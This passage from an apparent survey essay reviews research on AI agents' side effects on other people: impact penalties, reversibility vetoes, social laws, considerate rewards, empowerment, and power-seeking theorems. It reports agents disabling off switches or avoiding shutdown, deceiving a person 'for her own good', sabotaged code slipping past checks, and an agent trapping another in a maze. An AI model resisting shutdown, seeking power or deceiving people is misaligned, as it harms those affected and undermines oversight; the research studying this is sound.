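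The main test of ethical behaviour used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing and hurting people. Five overseers scored matters such as harm, honesty and respect for other people's autonomy. In one game, violations fell from 21.5% of steps to 12.7%, while reward stayed about the same (54.0 without the penalty and 55.5 with it). A stricter target of 5% cut violations to 6.2% but reduced the reward to 39.5. With a coding agent, the method also kept the rate of sabotaged work getting through near the chosen targets, though the agent solved fewer problems.

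The formula resembles AUP's, but it uses overseers' scores to account for other people's interests, while AUP uses the agent's own abilities as a proxy. Like AUP's, it takes the absolute value of each change, so it penalizes even an action that every overseer considers better than the default. The method controls a long-run average, which makes it less suitable for preventing rare disasters.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) returns to reversibility, but uses a veto instead of a penalty. Before an agent changes a booking or a customer's record, the system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. Across six models and three kinds of customer service, the veto raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better on airline bookings, but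 stronger agents often did worse. One model's average on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Task scores don't show how much harm the veto prevented, but they suggest it also blocked a good deal of useful work.

Designers can also penalise harm to particular people. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that penalising harm to an absent team cut the share of harmful favours between language-model agents from 43.9% to 24.1%. But favours of all kinds also fell, from 77.5% of tasks to 70.5%.

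Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends AUP to agents that can't observe everything. Such an agent has only probabilities for what state the world is in, so the penalty compares the average value of each auxiliary goal under the agent's beliefs before and after it acts. In the cake example, Nayebi's strict ranking of low impact above the task would rule out both cakes, since doing nothing has no impact. In Nayebi's one-step game, the agent's best move is to wait for a person, who then lets it act or switches it off. A separate, higher-ranked objective covers preserving the off switch, so this doesn't depend on a good choice of auxiliary goals.

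### How AUP differs from a shared goal

Wentworth and Lorell's chef, who works for the restaurant's success, also leaves eggs for other dishes. She and a robot with an AUP penalty often behave alike, but for different reasons.

| | Chef who shares the restaurant's goal | Robot with an AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Whose abilities does it protect? | Those of everyone whose work the restaurant needs | Its own |
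| Does it avoid gains in ability? | No, she welcomes them if they help the restaurant | Yes, as much as losses |
| Does it have a reason to be visible? | Yes, so that colleagues can plan around her | No |

Suppose the robot locks the pantry and keeps the key. It can still make bread and omelettes as well as before, so its values stay at 8 and 6 and the penalty is zero. But the cook can no longer make anything. AUP uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for everyone's. This works for a broken vase, which nobody can use, but not when the agent keeps an ability that others lose. The chef has a reason to leave the pantry open because the restaurant needs the cook's dishes.

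On the other hand, AUP can protect things that the shared goal leaves out. Once the baker has the only cake she wants, she doesn't mind if the oven melts. AUP would still penalize a robot for melting the oven if any of the robot's auxiliary goals involved baking, and nobody would have to specify the kitchen's purpose.

The two differ more clearly when values rise. Suppose the robot could fetch more eggs before baking a plain cake, so that its value for bread stayed at 8 and its value for omelettes rose from 6 to 10. The reward would still be 4, but the change would also be 4, so the score would be 2, lower than for either of the other cakes. Under a measure that counted only losses, it would score 4 and rank first. The chef should restock the eggs whenever that helps the restaurant.

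But the penalty on gains also kept the agent from disabling its off switch. More generally, it discourages an agent from gathering power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The chef has no such penalty, so if she is convinced that the restaurant would do better with her in charge of every station, her goal gives her a reason to take them over.

A robot that leaves the eggs in a strange place knows where they are, so none of its values change and it receives no penalty when the cook has to search for them. AUP may even give it a slight reason not to tell the cook where they are, because if he then uses the eggs, the robot's own value for omelettes goes down. To penalize the robot for the search, the measure would have to include what the cook can do. Methods that directly score other agents' welfare attempt this.

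## Can an agent protect other agents' goals without knowing them?

Drivers who keep to the same side of the road protect each other's journeys without knowing where anyone is going. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed giving robots similar rules. They had in mind a planned building at Stanford with a hundred or so mobile robots, many of them programmed by different people. No programmer could foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated whenever they met might spend nearly all their time negotiating. A social law prevents most conflicts by restricting every robot's actions in advance.

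### Rules that keep goals within reach

A social law is a list of pairs (a, φ), where a is an action and φ describes the states in which no agent may take it. The designer also chooses a set of focal states that agents may want to reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents legally do.

In the kitchen example, there are two doors that nobody can see through, and the focal states are "in the kitchen" and "in the dining room". Without a law, no plan is certain to work, because somebody may be coming the other way through either door. Banning the use of both doors would prevent every collision, but it wouldn't be useful, because nobody could move between the rooms. The designer instead needs to ban people in the dining room from using the left door and people in the kitchen from using the right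 one. Everyone can then leave the kitchen by the left door and enter it by the right, whatever they are carrying and whatever their reason.

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed traffic laws for robots on a square grid. Their simplest law, for robots that can't sense each other, requires every robot to keep moving along the same winding route through every cell. No two robots collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach the cell just behind it.

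Robots that can see into neighbouring cells can do much better. Another law lays one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and adds intricate rules for the blocks between the streets. As long as the number of robots is at most on the order of √n, a robot that would need t steps alone can always arrive in about t + 2n steps. On a large grid, a trip that would take n steps alone therefore takes about 3n at worst, and each robot still chooses its own destinations.

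Shoham and Tennenholtz suggested laws for robots that share a workshop, such as putting public tools back and telling other robots where to find a tool one has used. Thirty years later, Wentworth and Lorell described a chef who handles her eggs in much the same way, but she works out what to do from the restaurant's goal, while the robots only have to obey the laws.

Finding a useful law can be difficult because each ban makes some actions dependable and rules out others. Suppose the baker can cool cakes on the windowsill only if nobody may open the window, but another chef needs to open it when he fries fish. Twenty such decisions give a designer about a million combinations to consider. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A designer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in time polynomial in the number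 of states.

The problem becomes manageable if an agent's state splits into a few components, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. Virtual prices also worked best when plans could be split up in a similar way. The designer also needs to solve the problem only once, before the robots start work.

Several laws may be useful in the same place. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, recommend choosing one that restricts agents as little as possible, so they can adapt when their goals or abilities change. In the kitchen, a law that also made everyone wait a minute at each door would be useful but not minimal.

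All these results assume that everyone obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that obeying some laws may be irrational when different designers build the agents. A waiter who is paid by the table may gain by using the wrong door whenever he thinks the way is clear. If he cared only about the restaurant, he would have less reason to take the risk.

### Leaving other agents' goals achievable

An agent that can't bind anyone else can still restrain itself. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, consider an agent that carries out a plan and then leaves the scene to somebody else. The plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached some goal beforehand and can't reach it afterwards. To compare plans, the designer lists pairs of a goal G and an agent i who might pursue it, and gives each pair a weight w. The score of a plan π is

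score(π) = Σ w(G, i) · I(i can't reach G after π)

where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Among the plans that achieve its own goal, the agent picks one with the lowest score. If each weight is the probability that agent i will act next and want G, the score is the probability of blocking whoever comes next.

The main example is a robot truck on its way to a factory. It leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If every weight is 1, the direct route scores 3, because it cuts the animals off from all three goals. But the truck can clean up to three cells, and a plan that cleans the right ones scores only 1.

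After the cleaner plan, the raccoon can still reach the fountain, but not by the route it had planned. Klassen and colleagues call this a policy side effect. If a goal becomes unreachable, every plan for reaching it fails, but a plan can also fail while the goal stays reachable, and the agent then has to plan again.

An ordinary planning program can find the least harmful plan for the truck if the designer gives it a larger problem. The program first achieves the truck's goal and saves a copy of the resulting state. From there it tries to reach each listed goal, using only the actions of the animal that has that goal, and restores the saved state after each attempt. Each goal it doesn't reach adds that goal's weight to a total penalty. The truck's plan is the part of the solution with the lowest total penalty that comes before the save.

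Klassen and colleagues compared this method with ordinary planning and with a method that changes as few facts about the world as possible. The table shows how many of the listed goals each plan blocked. It leaves out two versions of the storage problem that only add irrelevant objects.

| Problem | Ordinary plan | Fewest changes | Goals protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals | 3 | 3 | 1 |
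| Floor tiles, first version | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor tiles, third version | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage, third version | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Six other problems | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first floor-tile problem, minimizing change reduced the number of unrequested changes from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. This is direct evidence that change is only a rough proxy for harm to others, but the table covers too few problems to show much about how often change is a poor measure of harm. Protecting goals took much longer, with 14 to 97 seconds of planning per problem compared with about half a second for an ordinary plan.

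Each goal counts separately toward the score. Suppose a cake and an omelette each need four eggs. If a robot leaves only four, either goal is still achievable on its own, so the score is zero, even though there are no longer enough eggs for both. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for the sequences of goals that may follow.

### Adding other people's welfare to the reward

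A goal can also stay achievable and become more trouble, as when a tall robot puts the salt on the top shelf. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, give a reinforcement learning agent a reason to notice the difference. When the agent finishes its task in a state s′, it receives an extra reward based on how well other people can expect to do from there:

r(s, a, s′) = α₁ r₁(s, a, s′) + γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

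Before the task is over, the agent receives only the first term, its ordinary reward r₁ multiplied by α₁. Each V is a value function that somebody might have, and P(V) is its probability. The designer can use several value functions to represent different people, or one person whose wishes are uncertain. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

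They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen where a robot prepares food and another agent cooks afterwards. They also tried a version based on Krakovna and colleagues' future tasks, in which the robot protects its own ability to do whatever the next cook will want. Each cell shows the robot's extra steps, followed by the next cook's.

| | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consideration | 0, blocked | 0, blocked | 0, blocked | 0, 0 |
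| Robot's own future ability | 1, 0 | 1, blocked | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Next cook's welfare | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, the robot has to close the fridge so that the remaining food doesn't spoil. It will do this whether it considers its own future cooking or the next cook's, because the two have the same abilities. In the peanut test, the next cook has an allergy. A robot that imagines cooking there itself wipes the kitchen down, which takes one step, but only a robot that considers the allergic cook spends two steps disinfecting it. In the salt test, the robot is tall, so it uses the top shelf if it considers only its own convenience. In the cookies test, the reward also encourages the robot to help the next cook by turning on an oven the robot doesn't need, which saves the cook two steps.

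This corrects a weakness of AUP, which let a robot lock the pantry as long as it kept the key. Here the robot would lose reward, because the cook can expect to do much worse without the pantry. But Alamdari and colleagues told the robot exactly what the next cook wanted and could do, so the tests show how valuable this information is to the robot but not how it could get it.

The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* also covers agents that work at the same time. In that case, the caring agent receives a share of the other agent's reward at each step. In one test, two agents each have to make a box, and they need the same key to enter the factory. The table gives their total rewards when α₁ is 1.

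| Weight on the other agent | Caring agent | Other agent | What the caring agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent use the key first |

By returning the key, the caring agent loses 1 point and saves the other agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the other's reward is enough. By letting the other agent go first, it loses 8 points and saves the other 8, so this is worthwhile only if it values the other's reward above its own. When a small sacrifice prevents a large loss, the designer doesn't need to choose the weight precisely. But too much weight can be wasteful. In a similar test where the agents took turns, a very caring agent carried extra materials to the factory for the next one, which lowered their average reward.

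The extra reward can also give an agent a reason never to finish. If other people lose a point for every step they take, their expected totals are negative, and the agent can avoid receiving a share of those totals by putting off the end of its task. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen under an optimal policy if the agent loses some reward at each step, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and the agent has some way of finishing.

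One way to estimate another agent's welfare is to imagine being in its position. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, trained a robot that shares a room with a cat. The robot uses its own experience to value a state in which the two have swapped places, and combines that value with its own:

target = β y + (1 − β) γ max Q(s_swapped, a)

Here y is the usual estimate of the robot's own value, the maximum is over its possible actions, and β measures selfishness. The robot earns a point for every step it keeps working, and a collision can disable it or hurt the cat. Selfish robots hurt the cat more often and survived more easily, since the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without hurting the cat.

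Swapping places works here because being hit is bad for both of them. It would fail the peanut test because a robot without allergies would imagine a clean kitchen and see nothing wrong.

### What other people know

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in what somebody knows or believes that the agent's objective didn't call for. A robot can leave people ignorant by moving things, as when it puts the eggs in a strange place and the cook doesn't know where they are. It can also give people false beliefs by changing the world without their noticing. Even a true belief can do harm, for example if it spoils a surprise party.

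To account for such effects, they replace V(s′) in the considerate reward with V(h, s′), where h is the history of what the person has observed. She chooses her actions based on what she has observed, but how well they turn out depends on the actual state. If she expects the plates to be in the corner cupboard and the robot has moved them, she will walk to the corner first, and V(h, s′) includes the wasted steps.

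Klassen and colleagues tested this in another simulated kitchen. Utensils start in the corner cupboard and dishes in the right-hand one, and the person can't see through the cupboard doors or watch the robot work. The table shows how many points the person lost because of each robot.

| Situation | Considers what she has seen | No consideration | Assumes she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants dishes and will check both cupboards | 0 | 7 | 0 |
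| She wants utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| She wants dishes and will check only one cupboard | 0 | She fails | 0 |
| The floor is wet, and a sign warns her | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A cupboard contains food that has expired | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The robot that didn't consider her put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. The one that assumed she could see everything chose the right-hand cupboard, which was closer for her. Only the robot that took her observations into account put each item back where it had found it, and it lost 4 points by doing so. It also walked round the warning sign, which the other two knocked over.

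In the first two rows, the robot could protect her goal without knowing whether she wanted dishes or utensils, because putting both back was safe either way. It did need to know that she wanted one or the other and where she would look first. Klassen and colleagues supplied this by writing her possible policies by hand. In the third row, the robot wrongly expected her to check the second cupboard as well, but putting everything back was still safe.

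In the last row, the robot closed a cupboard so that she wouldn't see the expired food and eat it. This helped her by keeping a fact from her. The reward depends only on how well she is expected to do, so it gives the robot a reason to leave things where people will look, but no general reason to be honest. It would also favour deceiving her whenever the robot estimated that a false belief would serve her better. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not directly penalize false beliefs.

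### Giving people more influence

All these methods require some description of what other people might want. Empowerment is an attempt to do without one. It measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next:

E(s) = I(A; S_H | s)

A is the sequence of her next H actions, and S_H is the state of the world after she takes them. I is mutual information, or how much we learn about one by knowing the other.

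Suppose a cook is equally likely to step north, south, east or west. If nothing is in her way, each choice takes her to a different place, and her next step carries 2 bits of information about where she will be. If boxes block the way north and east, those choices leave her where she is, and the figure drops to 1.5 bits. An assistant that maximizes her empowerment will move a box out of the way without working out where she is going.

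The original definition of empowerment is based on the most information that any pattern of choices could carry. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use effective empowerment, which depends on the choices the person tends to make. This should favour states she wants over states she could reach but never would. They found that agents trained this way could assist in a grid with obstacles and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

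*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, which often write a long passage that starts well and then builds on a wrong guess. Routine code is predictable, so a programmer has little influence on the outcome when she types it herself. The assistant should write the routine code and stop where she has a decision to make.

To train it, they took programs that people had written, cut each one at a random point, and used a language model to judge how predictable the continuation was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation for which

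−log₂ P(continuation) < η

where P is the probability the model gives to the text and η is a threshold. With η set to 1, for example, the continuation must be more than 50% likely. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the first three together have a probability of 0.68, and adding the fourth reduces it to 0.27. The assistant learns to write three words and stop.

In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, it raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% compared with an ordinary fine-tuned assistant. These results are encouraging for a method that used no human ratings. However, they mostly concern when to stop writing, and predictable text can be important.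 A programmer may want to decide for herself about a line that most people would write without thinking.

Empowerment also depends on what counts as a different state. Alamdari and colleagues pointed out that empowerment may include control over features of the world that nobody wants to control. For example, an assistant could greatly increase a cook's empowerment by giving her a panel with a thousand light switches, even if she doesn't care which lights are on.

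### When helping one person hinders another

An assistant that increases one person's influence may reduce somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied an assistant that helps a user while a bystander pursues goals in the same space. They compared the bystander's total empowerment over time, J, under the trained assistant with J under a reference assistant that acts at random:

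D = J(reference) − J(trained)

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. The experiment used 400 small grids with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. Some assistants learned to maximize the user's empowerment, and others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
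|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Helping with an inferred goal was at least as bad in every row, and much worse when the assistant could freeze people, so the problem isn't limited to empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing a particular goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The assistants that maximized empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less to gain by stopping them.

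Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal, or arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. Others harmed the bystander by failing to act. In one grid, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant didn't move it because the user never needed to go to that corner.

Not freeing the bystander counts as disempowerment because the trained assistants are compared with one that moves boxes at random, which will sometimes free the bystander by accident. An idle assistant never would, so the percentages would probably be different if Yang and colleagues had used one as the reference. The percentages also include any loss, however small, so they show that the effect is common in these grids but not how serious it usually is.

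Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. Suppose the trained assistant takes actions that help the user but harm the bystander more often than the reference does, by a total of η over time, and each does at least δ of harm. If everything else the assistant does offsets at most ε of that harm, the bystander loses whenever ηδ is greater than ε. The proof is little more than adding up harms and benefits, but it shows that the harm depends on how often the assistant takes such opportunities as well as on whether the room offers them.

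The obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this in 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander gained empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant change in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, so some conflicts of interest remain even when the assistant takes both of them into account.

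### What the designer still has to supply

None of these methods needs to be told exactly what another agent wants, but each needs something in its place.

| | Who the others are | What they might want | How to weigh them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social laws | Everyone the law binds, and what they can do | The focal states | The law must work for all of them |
| Planning to protect goals | A list of agents and their actions | A list of goals or plans | A weight for each |
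| Considerate reward | The people behind the value functions | A probability for each value function | Caring coefficients |
| Empowerment | The user, and any bystander to be included | Which differences between states count, and how far ahead to look | A weight for each person |

An agent can't be considerate towards somebody the designer has left out. The robot's reward doesn't include a value function for the taxi driver whose street the deliveries block, and whose value functions it should include is a question about the final goal. Including more people also takes more information. For example, to add a bystander to the sum of empowerments, the assistant must know what actions that bystander could take.

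A list of possible goals can be incomplete too. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot may disturb the world further to protect the goals on its list, and so ruin unlisted ones. Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning the likely value functions by watching people, surveying many of them or running simulations. They haven't tried this in a realistic setting, and they note that a robot with the wrong probabilities may do harm while appearing considerate.

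The designer also has to decide how to combine the goals. In one test, six agents take turns playing with the same doll, and the first has to decide where to leave it. If the first agent maximizes the others' average welfare, it puts the doll near the majority. If it considers only the worst case, it puts the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If it gets no credit for improvements and loses reward for making anyone worse off, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would inconvenience somebody.

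Weights for particular people can have equally large effects. In another test by Alamdari and colleagues, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. A robot that gives the owner a weight of 1 goes around the garden. With a weight of 10, each trespass counts as a loss of 200 points, so the robot also gives up 50 points to build a fence that forces the next person to take the longer path. The outcome also depends on the units used to measure each person's reward, as with any sum of utilities.

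## Do different goals lead to the same constraints, or to conflict?

Wentworth and Lorell suggest how an agent might avoid obstructing others without knowing who they are or what they want. Suppose clean plates, empty counter space and money are the only things in the restaurant that most goals require. A chef who keeps them available will rarely get in anyone's way, whatever the others are cooking. She needn't share their final goal either, because the list of things most goals require would be the same whether she works for the restaurant, wants to win a prize or is saving up to leave. Wentworth and Lorell hope that something similar holds for the world as a whole, so that an agent could avoid obstructing people in general by leaving those things alone.

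The usual argument about instrumental convergence starts from the same premise and concludes that most agents have a reason to take such things before anyone else does.

The premise can't settle this question because it concerns what is useful, not who should have it. Unlike the chef who works for the restaurant, a chef who wants a prize has reason to reserve plates for her own later dishes. If two such chefs each want six clean plates in reserve and there are only eight, following the same rule brings them into conflict.

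When agents' goals overlap, considerate behaviour is easier to define but interferes more with each agent's own goal. If one chef needs only the oven and the other only the grill, neither loses anything by leaving the other's equipment alone. If both need the oven, each knows the other would like it left free, but leaving it free delays her own cake.

In the discussion of the essay, Harms predicted that an agent devoted to generally useful things would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and he saw no reason for it to respect agents with other goals. He asked whether he would get to spend money that the agent had in its pocket. Wentworth replied that the agent would build such things only where this didn't interfere with the subgoals of a wide variety of terminal goals, and that it would leave them easy for others to use. His reply describes the constraint he hopes for,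 but it doesn't explain why an agent with its own use for the money would accept it.

Wentworth's version, which uses virtual property rights, has the same gap. Agents could all agree that an hour of oven time is a unit worth owning and still disagree about who owns the next hour.

### What most goals favour

The best-known mathematical version of the premise comes from a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad restates in detail. It defines an agent's power in a state s as

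power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V\*(s) is the value of s under the best policy for the reward function R, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power is roughly how well an agent could expect to do from s if it didn't yet know its goal.

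A small map shows how this works:

pantry ← start → kitchen ⇄ dining room

A robot must choose between the pantry, where the door locks behind it for good, and the kitchen, from which it can walk to the dining room and back. It can stay in any of these three rooms indefinitely. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 points per step in some order, and the discount factor γ is above 0.5, so the robot gives enough weight to later rewards.

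| Pantry | Kitchen | Dining room | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Pantry |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Pantry |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Kitchen |

The robot's power is 2 in the pantry, which is the average reward there. It is about 2.67 in the kitchen, where the robot can choose the better of two rooms. The kitchen is better for four of the six possible goals.

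We can see why without counting. Swapping the rewards of the pantry and the kitchen turns any row that favours the pantry into one that favours the kitchen, but the reverse isn't always true. In the fourth row, the robot goes to the kitchen to reach the dining room, and it still does so after the swap.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the futures that one action opens up include a relabelled copy of those that another action opens up, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second. A designer who is unsure of the agent's goal can apply the same result to her probabilities for different goals. Like the pantry, shutdown is a state the agent can't leave, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

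The same reasoning can favour restraint. A robot that breaks a vase gives up every future in which the vase is whole, so most goals give it some reason to leave the vase alone. But the robot is the only agent on the map. If it could lock a cook in the pantry and have the other two rooms to itself, the formula would count the robot's options but not the cook's.

Turner and colleagues conjectured that an agent that cares about the distant future will tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad points out that they offered little argument for this. Their theorems show that options are useful to whoever has them. To conclude that different goals lead to the same constraints, or that they lead to conflict, we need a further premise about how agents treat each other.

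### Why counting goals predicts less than it seems to

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent from the theorems. A robot whose rewards are 3, 2 and 1 will enter the pantry, even though four of the six rearrangements of those rewards would send it to the kitchen. The count matters only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of those other goals. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he had a fifty-fifty chance of becoming one. How likely each goal is depends on how people train the agent, which the theorems leave out.

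The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Similarly, we could add three storerooms behind the robot's pantry and let it walk freely among them. A very patient robot with a different reward for each room would then choose the pantry side for two thirds of the possible orderings.

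If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to stop them from resisting shutdown. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see little difference between one storeroom and another, then counting states was a poor guide. The second answer seems more plausible, and it also weakens the hopeful claim, because a constraint that suits most imaginable goals may not suit the goals that training is likely to produce.

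Thorstad points out that an agent may find something useful and still not take it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might leave an agent with fewer options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. An agent's reasons to leave people their resources may therefore come from its values or from its own interest in having those people around.

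In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of the premise. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals we know almost nothing about. He assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes, that no assignment is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

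Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about. He proves that if one choice lets an agent achieve every mix of outcomes that another does, and some others as well, the agent is more likely to take the first. If that choice extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly take it, and will even accept a small enough risk to get it. With a little idealisation, this covers survival and free information, because an agent that survives can do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, and an agent that receives free information can ignore it.

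Most real choices aren't like this, because nearly every action closes off something. Suppose a customer will receive a chocolate, lemon or carrot cake. She can rule one out and get each of the others with probability 1/2. Or she can name a favourite and get it with probability 3/5, and each of the others with probability 1/5. The table shows her expected utility if each cake is worth either 1 or 0 to her.

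| | Strike one off | Name a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes one cake and is happy with the other two | 1 | 0.8 |
| She wants one cake and dislikes the other two | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A customer who is easy to please wants the option that gives her the power to avoid a bad outcome, while one who is hard to please wants the option that gives her the power to secure a good one. Neither option gives a customer more power in a sense that would predict her choice whichever kind she is. Tarsney uses a more general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can be a convergent instrumental goal in his sense.

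This matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless they already expect to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get it. But in a world with many powerful agents, none of which has a realistic chance of anything close to absolute power, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do.

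Tarsney also notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. They lose this power once they want different toppings and won't give way, because one can then be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. He leaves open exactly when seeking power means disempowering others. We would need to know this to choose between the two readings of convergence.

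### Two agents on a grid

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) tested this by placing two agents on the same grid. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI. At each step, each agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. A reward function assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every pair of positions, so each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions.

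H learns first. For each of many reward functions, it finds the best policy while A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze H's policies and let A find the best response to each, under its own reward function. H never adapts to the trained A. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed while it learns.

The power of each agent at a given pair of positions is

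power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

This is the earlier formula with two changes. The average is over pairs of reward functions, one for each agent, and V is the value the agent gets when both follow their learned policies. This value is the best A can do against H, but usually not the best H can do against A, because H learned its policy before A was trained.

Harris and Suo then calculated the correlation between the two agents' power across all pairs of positions. The correlation is close to 1 if the positions that are good for one agent are also good for the other, and negative if one tends to gain where the other loses.

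The first experiment used a three-by-three grid, which has 81 pairs of positions. When both agents always had the same reward function, the correlation was necessarily 1 because they always received the same rewards. H benefited from A's freedom to move. H's power was slightly higher with A in the centre and H in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914).

When the two reward functions were independent, the correlation fell to about −0.5. H now had the most power when it was in the centre and A was in a corner. The agents' goals were not opposed, and the agents could pass through each other, yet H did worse when A had more options. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default.

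They also tested cases in between by giving the agents identical reward functions some of the time and independent ones the rest. The correlation rose above zero once the reward functions were identical about 20% of the time. This threshold depends on the way the reward functions were mixed. An AI with a one in five chance of wanting exactly what a person wants is quite different from one that is certain to share a fifth of that person's goals.

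### What happens when the agents can block each other

An agent's foresight matters more on larger maps. In experiments with a single agent, Harris had found that a short-sighted agent in a maze has the most power at junctions, where many moves are immediately available. A far-sighted agent's power is concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze, from which it can reach everything fairly quickly. If several far-sighted agents want the same few cells, we might expect them to compete.

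Harris and Suo put both agents in a maze with 31 open cells and gave them independent reward functions. They ran the experiment once with the agents allowed to share a cell and once with a rule against it, so an agent standing in a corridor blocked the way. The table shows the correlation between the agents' power.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
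| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding overlap reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. When two agents are next to each other, each blocks one of the other's moves, so both lose power and do better by keeping apart. The rule lowered H's power from 0.680 to 0.640 in one position where the agents were neighbours, but only from 0.653 to 0.651 in another where they were farther apart. So the rule gave the agents a small shared interest, much as the cook and the waiter both want to avoid a collision.

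The same rule made the conflict worse for far-sighted agents. The maze has a dead-end corridor at the upper right, where A can trap H by standing at the entrance. A had its highest power when H was in the corridor and A was close enough to block it. Signs of this appeared fairly abruptly once γ was somewhere above 0.9. The option to trap H was valuable to A even though A would have to give up its own freedom of movement to keep H there. Harris said in a reply to a reader that A preferred to keep its own options open.

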